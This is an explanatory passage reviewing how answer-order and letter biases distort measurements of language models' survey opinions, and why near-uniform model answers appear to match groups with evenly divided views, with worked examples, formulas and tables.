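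Other small models also show order effects. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, flipping the response scale moved Phi-3-mini's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or most of a step on a five-point scale. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found systematic order effects in Gemma 12B, Mistral 7B and Llama 8B. The effects were modest for Gemma, whose Wasserstein distance ranged from 0.267 to 0.285 across orders.

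### Order effects in the leading models

On questions with a correct answer, the order of the options now makes little difference to the strongest models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) used questions from the US law school admission test. Shuffling the options changed 0.5% to 6.2% of answers from frontier models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Small models changed 25% to 30% of their answers with no overall gain or loss in accuracy, a pattern the paper attributes to randomness rather than position bias.

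Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer to every MMLU question beside A, then B, then C, then D, and measured how far accuracy changed. The table gives the gap between the best and worst letter, in percentage points:

| Model | Answering directly | After "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
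| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that increasing model size greatly reduces the bias, though the trend is inconsistent when models answer directly. For example, Qwen3-235B has a larger gap than Qwen3-32B. Reasoning before answering helps more reliably, and they describe models trained to reason at length as nearly immune. But reasoning does little to help the first-token method, which reads the probabilities before the model has written anything.

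The order of the options can still matter a great deal in opinion questions, because they have no right answer for a model to choose wherever it appears. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, asked four recent models which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. Each model saw all 496 possible pairs of 32 qualities in both orders, with reasoning turned off. Swapping the two options reversed the choice in nearly half of the decisive pairs for Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. Yazan does not list the other two models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 4 31B, as having this problem.

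Some of these reversals may be due to randomness rather than order. A model that chose by coin toss would reverse its choice on about half of the pairs. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) tested three closed models on the same MMLU questions in different orders, and also repeated one order unchanged. Two of the models changed their answers about as often when the order stayed the same as when it changed. Separating order effects from randomness requires more than one run in each order.

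With such repeats, the average effect can be small. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with users, collected 33 answers to each question from each model, 12 of them with the options flipped. Listing an answer first made the models choose it only 2.1 percentage points more often, and in 82.7% of cases a model gave the same answer all 33 times. GPT-5 mini was the exception in a separate check. It leaned toward the first option by 15.8 points when restating its answer openly but toward the last option by 23.3 points in a yes-or-no format, so a correction that assumes one fixed direction of bias would fail even within this one model.

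Controlling for order doesn't make a model resemble the population either. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6-sol answer eight Korean policy questions as 640 different citizens. Each question offered two positions, without letters and in random order, so a preference for one place in the list should largely cancel out. The model's answers still differed from the real ones by an average of 31 percentage points and were often much more one-sided.

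Some new studies still present the answer options in a single order. Didenko and colleagues measured the cultural values of 20 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by asking them to choose between two courses of action. They kept the order fixed after a pilot test found that it had no substantial effect, but they did not record how many questions or which models the pilot covered. In 141 scenarios, they could identify which option expressed the value being counted, and that option came second in 129 of them. Any preference for the second option would therefore raise a model's score for those values.

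## What remains after averaging over answer orders

Survey researchers have long dealt with order effects by varying the order of the options between respondents, so that no option gains overall from its position. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied the same method to language models by averaging each model's answers over many orders.

### How the averaging works

For each order, the researchers read the probabilities of the letters with the first-token method and credit each one to the option beside that letter. They then average what each option has collected. With $M$ orders, the adjusted response for option $o$ is

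$$\bar{P}(o) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} P_j(o)$$

where $P_j(o)$ is the probability of the letter that stands beside $o$ in order $j$. A-bias comes from the same prompts, but to measure it the researchers average by letter instead of by option.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "A", 0.3 to "B" and 0.1 to "C" on a three-option question, whatever the options are. Each option appears beside each letter in two of the six possible orders, so its average probability is one third. Averaging also removes position bias, whichever of the two biases is larger, because the letters stay in alphabetical order and an option that changes letter also changes position.

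Testing every order is impractical for long lists. The nine options of the race question, for example, can be arranged in 362,880 ways. The researchers therefore used at most 5,000 orders for such lists, and at most 50 for OpenAI's models. These limits probably matter little. With 50 random orders, a model that always answered "A" on the race question would get a normalised entropy of about 0.96 instead of 1, because some options would be labelled "A" more often than others by chance.

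A version that takes less compute, which Zheng and colleagues call cyclic permutation, moves every option along by one place at a time. Four options then need only four orders, and each option still appears beside each letter once. This balances the letters but not the order of neighbouring options, since the same option follows "Male" unless "Male" comes last. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations*, tested how much this matters on exam questions with two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. They compared the answer from the four shifts of the original list with the answer from the four shifts of the reversed list. The two answers differed on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger one, so a balanced set of four orders still leaves some order effects.

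### The census questions after averaging

After averaging, base models of every size had a normalised entropy of about 1 on every census question, even the one about giving birth, where the census answers are lopsided. Entropy also no longer rose with model size, so the earlier rise came mainly from the letters and order of the answers.

The instruction-tuned models' adjusted entropy varied much more from question to question, so the content of the questions did affect their answers. But their adjusted entropy was still generally higher than the entropy of the census answers.

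Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then measured how far each model's adjusted responses were from those of the US population, the population of each state, and a uniform baseline that gives every option equal probability. They used KL divergence, averaged over the 25 questions. Every model was closer to the uniform baseline than to the country or any state. For base models this follows from their near-uniform answers, but it was also true of the tuned models. Tuning moved models away from uniform without consistently moving them toward the census. It clearly reduced the distance to the census only among the largest models, at around 70 billion parameters and above.

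GPT-4's answers came closest to the human answers, but they were closer to the census than to the uniform baseline on only 6 of the 25 questions.

GPT-4 may still have learned something about the population on the other 19 questions, because a model can lean strongly in the right direction and still count as closer to uniform. Suppose that 98% of people answer "No" to the birth question and that a model gives "No" a probability of 0.80. Its KL divergence is 0.43 from the population and only 0.28 from uniform, so it counts as closer to uniform. It would have to give "No" more than about 0.83 to count as closer to the population. On the question about sex, where the census itself is almost uniform, a model needs to give "Female" only a little over 0.504. The count treats these two questions alike, although the second provides almost no evidence of what a model has learned. The average divergence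 is more informative because it takes account of how large each gap is.

The 50 states also add less evidence than 50 independent groups would, because their populations answer many of these questions similarly. The researchers ran a stronger check by repeating the analysis with the Pew polls from OpinionQA and the international surveys from GlobalOpinionQA. They left out OpenAI's models because of the cost. All the models they tested were again closer to the uniform baseline than to any human group.

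### Telling a model's questionnaires from real ones

In the results so far, the models answered each question separately. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also had them fill in the whole census questionnaire in sequence, with a summary of the earlier answers in each prompt. They sampled each answer from the model's probabilities. They collected 100,000 completed questionnaires from each model except GPT-4, from which they collected 500.

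The researchers mixed the questionnaires each model completed with an equal number completed by people, then trained a program called a classifier to tell the two apart. Guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time for every model, whether the options were in the census order or randomised.

For a model with near-uniform answers, this mostly repeats the earlier result. If a model says "Yes" to the birth question half the time and 2% of people do, a classifier that sees only this question and labels every "Yes" as the model's is right 74% of the time. With three equally lopsided questions, its accuracy would rise to about 91% if people's answers to them were independent. The test is more informative for the tuned models, whose answers vary with the question. A model could match the population on each question separately and still fail by combining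 answers in ways that real people rarely do.

The accuracy also gives a lower bound on the total variation distance between the two sets of questionnaires, which is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they have no overlap. The best possible accuracy is one half plus half of this distance, so an accuracy of 90% implies a distance of at least 0.8. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give the bound as 0.9, which is too high unless the accuracy is 95%.

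The classifier was at least 99% accurate on a questionnaire from the 2016 American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters. Argyle and colleagues (2023) had used the same questionnaire and found that GPT-3 could predict a real person's answer to one question fairly well from that person's other answers. The two results are compatible because Argyle and colleagues gave the model a real person's answers, while Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave it a blank questionnaire.

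### When averaging hides a preference

Averaging does not force a model's answers to be uniform. Suppose two hypothetical models answer the question about sex. The first gives "A" a probability of 0.9 in both orders, so "Male" gets 0.9 as option A and 0.1 as option B, which averages to 0.5. The second gives "Male" 0.9 in both orders, so its average is still 0.9. However, an average of 0.5 does not prove that the content had no effect on a model's answers.

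That doesn't follow if letter bias is strong. The reason is easier to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two options' probabilities. Log-odds of 0 mean an even split, and log-odds of 3 mean about 95 to 5. Suppose the effects of the letter and the content add up on this scale, with the letter contributing 3 toward "A" and the content contributing 0.5 toward "Male". Without letter bias, the model would give "Male" a probability of 0.622.

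When "Male" is option A, the model's preference for "Male" and its bias toward the letter A add up to log-odds of 3.5, which gives "Male" a probability of 0.971. When "Male" is option B, the bias works against the preference, and the log-odds of −2.5 give "Male" a probability of 0.076. The average of the two probabilities is 0.523, so a preference of 62 to 38 looks like an almost even split.

This happens because probabilities can't go above 1. In the first order the letter alone has already pushed "Male" to 0.953, which leaves the content little room to add anything. The table gives the averaged probability of "Male" for three strengths of content preference, with invented figures throughout:

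| Letter pull toward "A" | Content alone gives 0.622 | Content alone gives 0.881 | Content alone gives 0.982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.622 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| 1 | 0.598 | 0.842 | 0.973 |
| 2 | 0.553 | 0.741 | 0.939 |
| 3 | 0.523 | 0.631 | 0.865 |
| 5 | 0.503 | 0.523 | 0.634 |

With a letter pull of 5, even a preference of 88 to 12 almost vanishes.

Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities avoids the problem. In the example, the average of 3.5 and −2.5 is 0.5, which converts back to a probability of 0.622. With more than two options, the equivalent method averages each option's log-probability over the orders, exponentiates the averages and rescales the results to sum to one.

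A researcher who wants to use the model as a simulated respondent needs the average probability, which is how often the model would choose "Male" if someone shuffled the options before each attempt. The average log-odds estimate the effect of an option's content apart from its letter, which is closer to what people mean when they ask whether a model has absorbed a group's views. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report only average probabilities.

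The shrinkage from averaging probably changes the result very little for the larger base models. Their answers were often close to uniform even before the correction, which rules out a strong letter pull. A model that splits 60 to 40 between "A" and "B" has a pull of about 0.4, and averaging would turn a content preference of 0.622 into 0.618. The smallest models, however, gave the same letter nearly every time. Their near-uniform averages alone can't show whether the content had no effect or an effect too small to show beside the letter's.

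Exam questions, which have correct answers to check against, offer some evidence that strong letter bias can hide information a model has about the answers. Zheng and colleagues found that llama-7B, a base model with a strong letter bias, got 33.7% of MMLU questions right with the usual prompt and 43.5% after averaging over four answer orders.

Khan and colleagues provide a more direct example. When they rounded the weights of Qwen3-0.6B to 4 bits, which saves memory, the model chose "A" 78% of the time. Averaged over four answer orders, its preferred option had a mean probability of 0.39 but was correct 48% of the time. With the original weights, the letter bias was much weaker and the figures were 0.58 and 55%. The averaged probability therefore understated the model's accuracy only when letter bias was strong, as expected from the illustration, though this is a single model.

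Exam results are little help in deciding which average to use. Khan and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between averaging probabilities and averaging their logarithms. With two options and both orders, the two methods always favour the same option, and an exam score depends only on which option has the highest average. A survey comparison also uses the size of the preference, so the choice of average can matter there.

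Averaging logarithms also has a practical weakness, because it depends on measuring very small probabilities accurately, and for some letters OpenAI's interface allowed only an upper bound. If the true probability is 0.0001 and the bound is 0.01, using the bound raises the average probability over two orders by only 0.005, but it raises the average logarithm by 2.3, more than enough to turn an even split into 90 to 10.

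### Estimating the letter bias and dividing it out

Instead of averaging every question over many orders, a researcher can estimate a model's letter bias once and remove it from each answer. Zheng and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, called PriDe. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the product of two parts, one for the letter and one for the option beside it:

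$$P(\text{letter}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \times P_{\text{content}}(\text{option})$$

Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms, so this is the assumption of the illustration above, extended to any number of options.

The researcher first presents a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, in all their cyclic orders and averages the logarithm of each letter's probability over those orders. Each option appears beside each letter equally often, so the content contributes the same amount to every letter's average, and any remaining difference is due to the letter. Averaging over the sample then gives one estimate of the bias toward each letter. For the remaining questions, the researcher uses a single order, divides each letter's probability by its estimated bias, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

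In the illustration, a pull of 3 corresponds to a letter share of 0.953 for "A" and 0.047 for "B". Dividing the model's probabilities, 0.971 and 0.029, by these shares and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives "Male" 0.622. Averaging the log-odds gives the same value but requires two prompts instead of one.

Real models fit the assumption less well. The table shows four of the 20 models that Zheng and colleagues tested on MMLU. "Bias" is again the standard deviation across the four letters, in percentage points. PriDe's estimate used 5% of the questions.

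| Model | Usual prompt: bias | Usual prompt: accuracy | Averaged: bias | Averaged: accuracy | PriDe: bias | PriDe: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-7B | 18.5 | 33.7% | 4.7 | 43.5% | 5.5 | 35.3% |
| llama-2-7B | 23.0 | 35.8% | 6.1 | 46.6% | 5.5 | 40.2% |
| llama-2-70B | 4.1 | 64.0% | 2.5 | 66.6% | 5.7 | 64.3% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 5.5 | 67.2% | 1.1 | 69.8% | 2.8 | 68.0% |

PriDe removed most of the bias from the two small models with about 1.15 times the compute of a single pass, compared with four times for averaging over answer orders. But it recovered much less accuracy than averaging did, and it slightly increased the bias of llama-2-70B, which had little to begin with. Across all 20 models, accuracy rose by a mean of 1.2 points with PriDe and 4.9 points with averaging.

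*One Bias Score, Two Factors* suggests a reason for the gap. It compares corrections on 41 models and 12 sets of questions, and measures separately how often answers change when the options are reordered and which letters the changing answers favour. PriDe made the changing answers less concentrated on the favoured letters but had almost no effect on how often answers changed. If the letter bias were the same for every question and PriDe estimated it exactly, dividing it out would have made the answers agree across orders. The bias may therefore vary between questions, although the comparison doesn't separate this from errors in the estimate.

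Averaging each option's log probabilities over all orders of a question would still remove letter bias that differed between questions, as long as the bias stayed the same across the orders of each question. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* tests a shortcut that multiplies each option's probabilities from one order and its exact reverse. This reduced by about a third the number of questions whose answer changed. With four options, reversing the list swaps A with D and B with C, so the shortcut cancels a steady preference for earlier letters but not a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones.

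The same comparison shows that a stable answer is not necessarily a genuine one. The shortcut raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, but it also raised by 6.2 points the share of questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in every order. Researchers can't identify such answers this way on an opinion survey, because it has no answer key.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, estimate the bias without reordering anything. They give the model a prompt in which "N/A" replaces the text it should judge. In one example, GPT-3 labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and it gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% when the review was just "N/A". They divide the probabilities of later answers by those from the empty prompt, averaged in practice over three empty inputs, so that an empty review would get 50% for each label. The method, called contextual calibration,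 improved the accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points on tasks such as classifying text.

Dividing by the model's answer probabilities for an empty input works only if the model treats that input as empty. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task where this fails. The model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and when both are "N/A" it leans toward yes, probably because the two texts match. Dividing by that result would add a bias instead of removing one. A survey question with "N/A" in place of every option could have a similar problem, since choosing from identical options is unusual.

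### Corrections in opinion surveys

Researchers do not appear to have applied PriDe or contextual calibration to language models' answers on multiple-choice opinion surveys. The nearest case is *How Gender Interacts with Political Values* (2024), which compares Czech language models with a survey of the Czech population. It measures the probability of the words "agree" and "disagree" in sentences about political statements. It also includes 100 politically neutral statements to measure how much the models lean toward either word when politics is not involved.

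This resembles contextual calibration, but the labels are meaningful words. A preference for the letter "A" can't be an opinion, so researchers can remove it without losing anything of interest. A general tendency to agree is harder to classify because people have it too, so researchers have to decide whether it belongs in the comparison.

Most survey studies that correct for order do so by varying it. *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, which found a large order effect in Phi-3-mini, collected half of its answers with the original scale and half with the scale reversed. Mixing them equally amounts to averaging the probabilities over two orders, so it can shrink a preference in the same way as averaging over all orders. But on a five-point scale, the middle option is third in both versions, so any bias toward the third position or its label remains.

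One advantage of flipping over using every order is that the scale still reads naturally. Only two of the 120 orders of a five-point scale run steadily from one end to the other. In the others, "Not at all" might appear between "A great deal" and "A fair amount". Confusing lists could therefore cause some of the flatness in a full average. This is less of a concern for the census questions, because most have options with no natural order, and it can't happen with only two options.

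## Why near-uniform answers match the groups with the most evenly spread opinions

When their responses are averaged over different orderings of the options, base models give every option nearly equal probability. A respondent with no opinions who picked at random would still align better with some groups than others, because some groups' answers are closer to uniform. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that this explains which groups the models seem to match, regardless of the text the models were trained on.

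### The alignment score of a uniform respondent

Suppose that a share $p$ of a group answers "Yes" to a yes-or-no question. A uniform respondent gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, so the Wasserstein distance between them is $|p - 0.5|$ and the alignment score is

$$\mathcal{A} = 1 - |p - 0.5|$$

A group scores 0.95 if 55% of its members answer "Yes" and 0.80 if 70% do. It also scores 0.80 if 70% answer "No", because the score depends only on how far the group is from an even split. Two groups with opposite opinions on every question would therefore get the same score, and a group that divided evenly on every question would score higher than both.

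Santurkar and colleagues describe a random baseline for OpinionQA that picks a single option for each question. On a question where 70% of a group answers "Yes", this baseline scores 0.70 if it picks "Yes" and 0.30 if it picks "No", for an average of 0.50. The average is the same for every group, so on yes-or-no questions the random baseline can't be used to show that near-uniform answers favour evenly divided groups. The effect is visible with a uniform baseline, which gives every option equal probability. *Beyond Averages* (2026), a study of how well models replicate human surveys, includes one to show how a predictor with no information about people's answers would perform.

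For a scale with $N$ options in order, let $F_i$ be the share of the group that chose one of the first $i$ options. The uniform respondent's running total after $i$ options is $i/N$, so the score is

$$\mathcal{A} = 1 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\left|F_i - \frac{i}{N}\right|$$

The formula applies wherever researchers use this score and the model's answers are close to uniform. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), for example, uses the same score.

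### Entropy is only a stand-in for closeness to uniform

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe the best-matched groups as those whose answers have the highest entropy. On a single yes-or-no question that is exact, since a more even split always has both a higher entropy and a higher score. With more options it is an approximation, as these invented groups show:

| Answers on a four-point scale | Normalised entropy | Score with a uniform respondent |
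|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Three of the groups have the same four shares assigned to different options, so their entropy is equal. The group that leans toward one end scores lower than the other two because its answers have to move further along the scale to become uniform. If the options are numbered 1 to 4, its average answer is 3.1, while the uniform average is 2.5. The Wasserstein distance is at least the gap between the averages, so this lean alone lowers the group's score by at least 0.6/3, or 0.20.

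The group that splits evenly between the two middle options has much lower entropy than the leaning group, yet it scores slightly higher. A near-uniform model therefore aligns better with groups whose answers balance around the middle of the scale, as well as with groups whose answers are spread out. This may partly explain why political moderates score so well.

Averaging over questions further weakens the link between score and entropy. Suppose one group splits 50 to 50 on one question and 90 to 10 on another, while a second group splits 70 to 30 on both. Both groups average a score of 0.80 with the uniform respondent, but their average entropies are 0.73 and 0.88. So we should expect a trend between score and entropy, with some scatter.

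The census study uses KL divergence instead, with the model first. For a uniform model $U$ and a group $Q$ with shares $q_1, \dots, q_k$, this is

$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, Q) = -\log k - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log q_i$$

The divergence between a uniform model and a group gives every option the same weight, even one that almost nobody chooses. For example, a group that splits 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001 over three options has a higher normalised entropy than one that splits 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 (0.64 against 0.58). But its divergence is also larger (1.67 against 0.51, using natural logarithms), because the uniform model puts a third of its probability on an option that one person in a thousand chose.

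If the group's distribution came first, the divergence would be $\log k \times (1 - H(Q))$, which depends only on entropy for a given number of options. The values would then be 0.40 for the nearly even two-way split and 0.46 for the other group, reversing the ranking. Because the study's measure puts the model first, the trend the study found between divergence and entropy doesn't follow from the definitions, but depends on how people in the different states answered.

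The similarity score for the global surveys, 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, behaves much like the alignment score on yes-or-no questions. Compared with a uniform respondent, a group split 55 to 45 scores 0.96 and a group split 70 to 30 scores 0.83, whichever side has the majority. On longer scales, the order of the options doesn't affect the score, so the three groups with equal entropy in the table would all score the same.

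### The trend across states, demographic groups and countries

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted each model's average divergence from each of the 50 US states against the average entropy of that state's answers. The plots cover GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, OpenAI's later models up to GPT-4, the Llama models, and a group that includes MPT and Pythia. In each group, divergence fell roughly linearly as entropy rose, so models were closest to the states with the most evenly spread answers. This happened both with the options in the Census Bureau's order and after averaging over many orders.

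With the answers in their usual order, some models were much closer to all the states than others were. Averaging removed most of these differences, which suggests that they came mainly from letter and position bias. Some differences remained among the tuned models.

The states are a fairly weak test because they are so similar, with average entropies between roughly 0.50 and 0.60. The Pew polls and the global surveys cover groups that disagree more. The researchers re-analyzed both, using OpinionQA's questions and groups for the Pew polls, and about 2,300 questions and some 60 countries for the global surveys. They scored each set with the same metric as the original study.

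In both sets, a group's score again rose with the entropy of its answers, especially after averaging. The published plots of this trend show six Llama models, three base and three tuned. On the Pew polls, the tuned models departed from the trend before averaging but closely matched the base models afterwards.

The researchers plot these trends with fitted lines but give no correlation coefficients, so it is hard to say how much of the variation between groups entropy explains. Their re-analysis of the opinion surveys includes none of the nine models that Santurkar and colleagues tested, because it left out OpenAI's models and the study did not include any from AI21.

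This gap probably doesn't matter much for the base models. The census experiment included the largest GPT-3 base model, and its averaged answers were close to uniform, like those of the other base models. If a model's answers are also near uniform on the Pew questions, its scores must be close to the uniform respondent's, whichever company built it.

Because the scores are based on the Wasserstein distance, a model that scores 0.98 with the uniform baseline will score within 0.02 of the uniform respondent with any group. Two such models' scores with a group can therefore differ by at most 0.04. Many gaps between groups in OpinionQA are about 0.03 or less, so this limit alone doesn't determine the ranking of groups. But a small departure from uniform often changes several groups' scores by the same amount, which keeps those groups in the same order. For example, if 70% of one group and 80%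 of another answer "Yes", a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.50 raises its score with both groups by 0.05.

### Why the ranking of groups survives the correction

It may seem odd that averaging over answer orders removes most differences between models and leaves the ranking of groups in place. The reason is visible when KL divergence is written in two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log q_i$$

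The first sum depends only on the model's answer distribution $P$, so it is the same for every group and doesn't affect their ranking. The second sum depends on the group's shares and is linear in the model's probabilities. The gap between two groups is therefore the same whether we average the model's answers over the orders first or compute the gap in each order and then average the gaps.

Take a model that always gives "A" a probability of 0.90, whatever the question. One group splits 60 to 40 and another splits 80 to 20, with the same option in the majority. The table gives the KL divergence with natural logarithms:

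| Group | Majority's option is "A" | Majority's option is "B" | Mean of the two orders | After averaging the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| 80 to 20 | 0.04 | 1.15 | 0.59 | 0.22 |

Before the correction, the more evenly divided group is closer to the model by 0.20 on average over the two orders, and the gap is the same afterwards. The correction lowers both divergences by 0.37, an amount that depends only on how strongly the model favours "A". For a model that gives "A" a probability of 0.60, it would lower them by only 0.02. The two models' divergences from each group would differ by about 0.35 before the correction and would be equal afterwards.

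The equality holds for the mean over all orders, but an uncorrected survey uses only one order. When the majority's option is "A", the 80 to 20 group is the closer match, so letter bias can change the ranking if the popular answers tend to be listed first. On the census question about giving birth, the popular answer, "No", comes second. A preference for "A" therefore moves a model's answers further from those of the most one-sided states and strengthens the trend.

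The alignment score behaves similarly on yes-or-no questions, as in the earlier example of a model that always gives "A" 0.70. In general, let $d$ be a group's distance from an even split, and let $e$ be the distance of the model's probability for "A" from 0.5. If the model ignores the content, the Wasserstein distance is $|d - e|$ when the majority's option is "A" and $d + e$ when it is "B". If each happens on half the questions, the average score is

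$$\mathcal{A} = 1 - \max(d, e)$$

Groups that are more one-sided than the model's letter bias get the same score as with a uniform respondent. More evenly divided groups all drop to a score of $1 - e$, so the bias can create ties between groups but can't reverse their ranking. For example, a model that always answers "A" scores 0.50 with every group.

Strong letter bias should therefore produce low scores and small gaps between groups. The scores of text-ada-001, the smallest of OpinionQA's tuned models, fit this pattern. After the single random shuffle that Santurkar and colleagues tried, the model scored 0.657 with people who had not finished high school and 0.650 with postgraduates. But neither research group measured A-bias for this model, so the cause is uncertain.

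The four base models in OpinionQA had larger gaps, and these were strikingly alike after the shuffle:

| Gap in alignment score | j1-grande | j1-jumbo | ada | davinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000, minus $100,000 or more | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| Less than high school, minus postgraduate | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.026 |
| Aged 18–29, minus 65 or over | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.031 |
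| Moderate, minus very liberal | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.023 |

These models range from 350 million to 178 billion parameters, yet the income, age and ideology groups fall in exactly the same order when ranked by how closely they match each model's answers. Before the shuffle, liberals ranked second among the five ideologies for davinci. Afterwards they ranked fourth, as they did for the other models.

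We would expect such agreement if the gaps came from the groups rather than the models. It would also fit Santurkar and colleagues' suggestion that all the base models learned from similar internet text. We have to look at the groups' own answers to choose between the two explanations.

### OpinionQA's findings for base models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared how close each group's answers in the Pew polls were to uniform. Base models had best matched people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, and these groups' answers were the closest to uniform among the income, ideology and religion groups, respectively. The models had poorly matched people aged 65 or over and the widowed, whose answers were the furthest from uniform among the age and marital groups, respectively.

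The comparison is incomplete because the re-analysis doesn't give the spread of answers for Mormons or for people who often attend religious services, whom Santurkar and colleagues also listed as poorly matched. The match on religion is also inexact. After the shuffle, all four base models scored highest with people whose religion was "nothing in particular", ahead of Catholics by 0.001 to 0.004. If Protestants and Catholics really had the most uniform answers of all 12 religious groups, a uniform respondent would score highest with them. The difference is small enough that it could come from the models' slight departures from uniform, or from using entropy instead of distance.

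Entropy, unlike internet text, could explain why the base models closely match people who never finished high school. A near-uniform model would match these people best if their answers were the most evenly spread. The re-analysis doesn't report entropy by education, but the base models' scores suggest that their answers were.

Members of an evenly spread group may disagree strongly with one another, or many may be unsure and choose almost at random. The scores can't distinguish these cases, so a high score with the poorest respondents is no evidence that a base model has absorbed what poor Americans think. Evidence of that would require the model to match the group better than a uniform respondent does, and by a larger margin than it does for other groups.

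Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the alignment score is more informative about differences between human groups than about the models. They suggest that the apparent shift of OpenAI's tuned models toward liberal, educated and wealthy people could also result from systematic biases. But they didn't run those models on the Pew polls, and the near-uniform argument doesn't directly apply to a model that puts almost all its probability on one answer.

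Durmus and colleagues' country results are also harder to reinterpret. The re-analysis did not include the one Anthropic model they tested, and that model's answers to some questions were far from uniform. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't report whether answers are unusually even in the United States, Canada and Australia, which the model seemed to match well.

Some of the global questions also list "Don't know" as an option. On a question with five options, a uniform respondent picks it with probability 0.20, which is probably far higher than the share of people who pick it in most countries. If researchers keep that option in the comparison, a country can look more similar to a near-uniform model simply because more of its people say they don't know.

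## Models that put almost all probability on one answer

A near-uniform model matches the groups with the most evenly spread answers, but some tuned models are far from uniform. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. It also showed the shift toward liberal, educated and wealthy people most clearly. Whether that shift is real depends partly on how the alignment score treats such concentrated probabilities.

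### The score of a model with only one answer

Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 1 on a yes-or-no question, and a share $p$ of a group answers "Yes". The Wasserstein distance between them is $1-p$, so the alignment score is

$$\mathcal{A} = 1 - (1 - p) = p$$

A uniform respondent scores the same with two groups that lean equally far in opposite directions. This model doesn't:

| Share of the group answering "Yes" | Normalised entropy | Score with a uniform respondent | Score with a model certain of "Yes" |
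|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

A group's score now also depends on which answer its majority gives. Because the model answers "Yes", a group scores higher when more of its members do too. The least divided group therefore scores best among those with a "Yes" majority, and the most divided scores best among those with a "No" majority.

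These effects don't cancel over a whole survey if the model usually sides with the majority. Suppose a group's majority is $0.5 + d$ on every question, and the model is certain of the majority's answer on a share $a$ of the questions and of the other answer on the rest. The average score is

$$\mathcal{A} = a(0.5 + d) + (1-a)(0.5 - d) = 0.5 + (2a-1)\,d$$

If a model puts all its probability on one answer and picks the majority's answer on 80% of the questions, it scores 0.56 against a group that always splits 60 to 40 and 0.68 against a group that always splits 80 to 20. A uniform respondent would score 0.90 and 0.70, which reverses the ranking. The model can therefore seem closer to a group just because that group is more united, even though it agrees with both majorities equally often. This is the opposite of the entropy effect, which makes a uniform respondent seem closer to the more divided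 group.

On longer scales, the distance is the average number of steps between the group's answers and the model's chosen option. A model that is certain of the second option on a four-point scale scores 0.77 with a group whose answers are split 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.57 with one whose answers are split 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4. The two sets of answers have equal entropy, but a larger share of the first group answered near the model's choice.

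KL divergence, the measure in the census study, can rank groups in the opposite order from the alignment score. For a model that puts all its probability on one option, it is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the group's share for that option, so a single unpopular choice raises the average a lot. If a model picks the majority's answer on nine questions out of ten, its average divergence is 0.41 from a state that always splits 98 to 2 and 0.35 from one that always splits 95 to 5, so the more divided state is closer. The alignment score is higher for the more united state, at 0.88 against 0.86. The model would have to pick the majority's answer about 97% of the time before the more united state was also closer by KL divergence.

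This may be why Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that even OpenAI's tuned models were closest to the states whose census answers were most evenly spread. We can't infer from that trend which groups the same models would match on OpinionQA, where the score penalises a wrong choice much less.

### Is text-davinci-003's liberal lean real?

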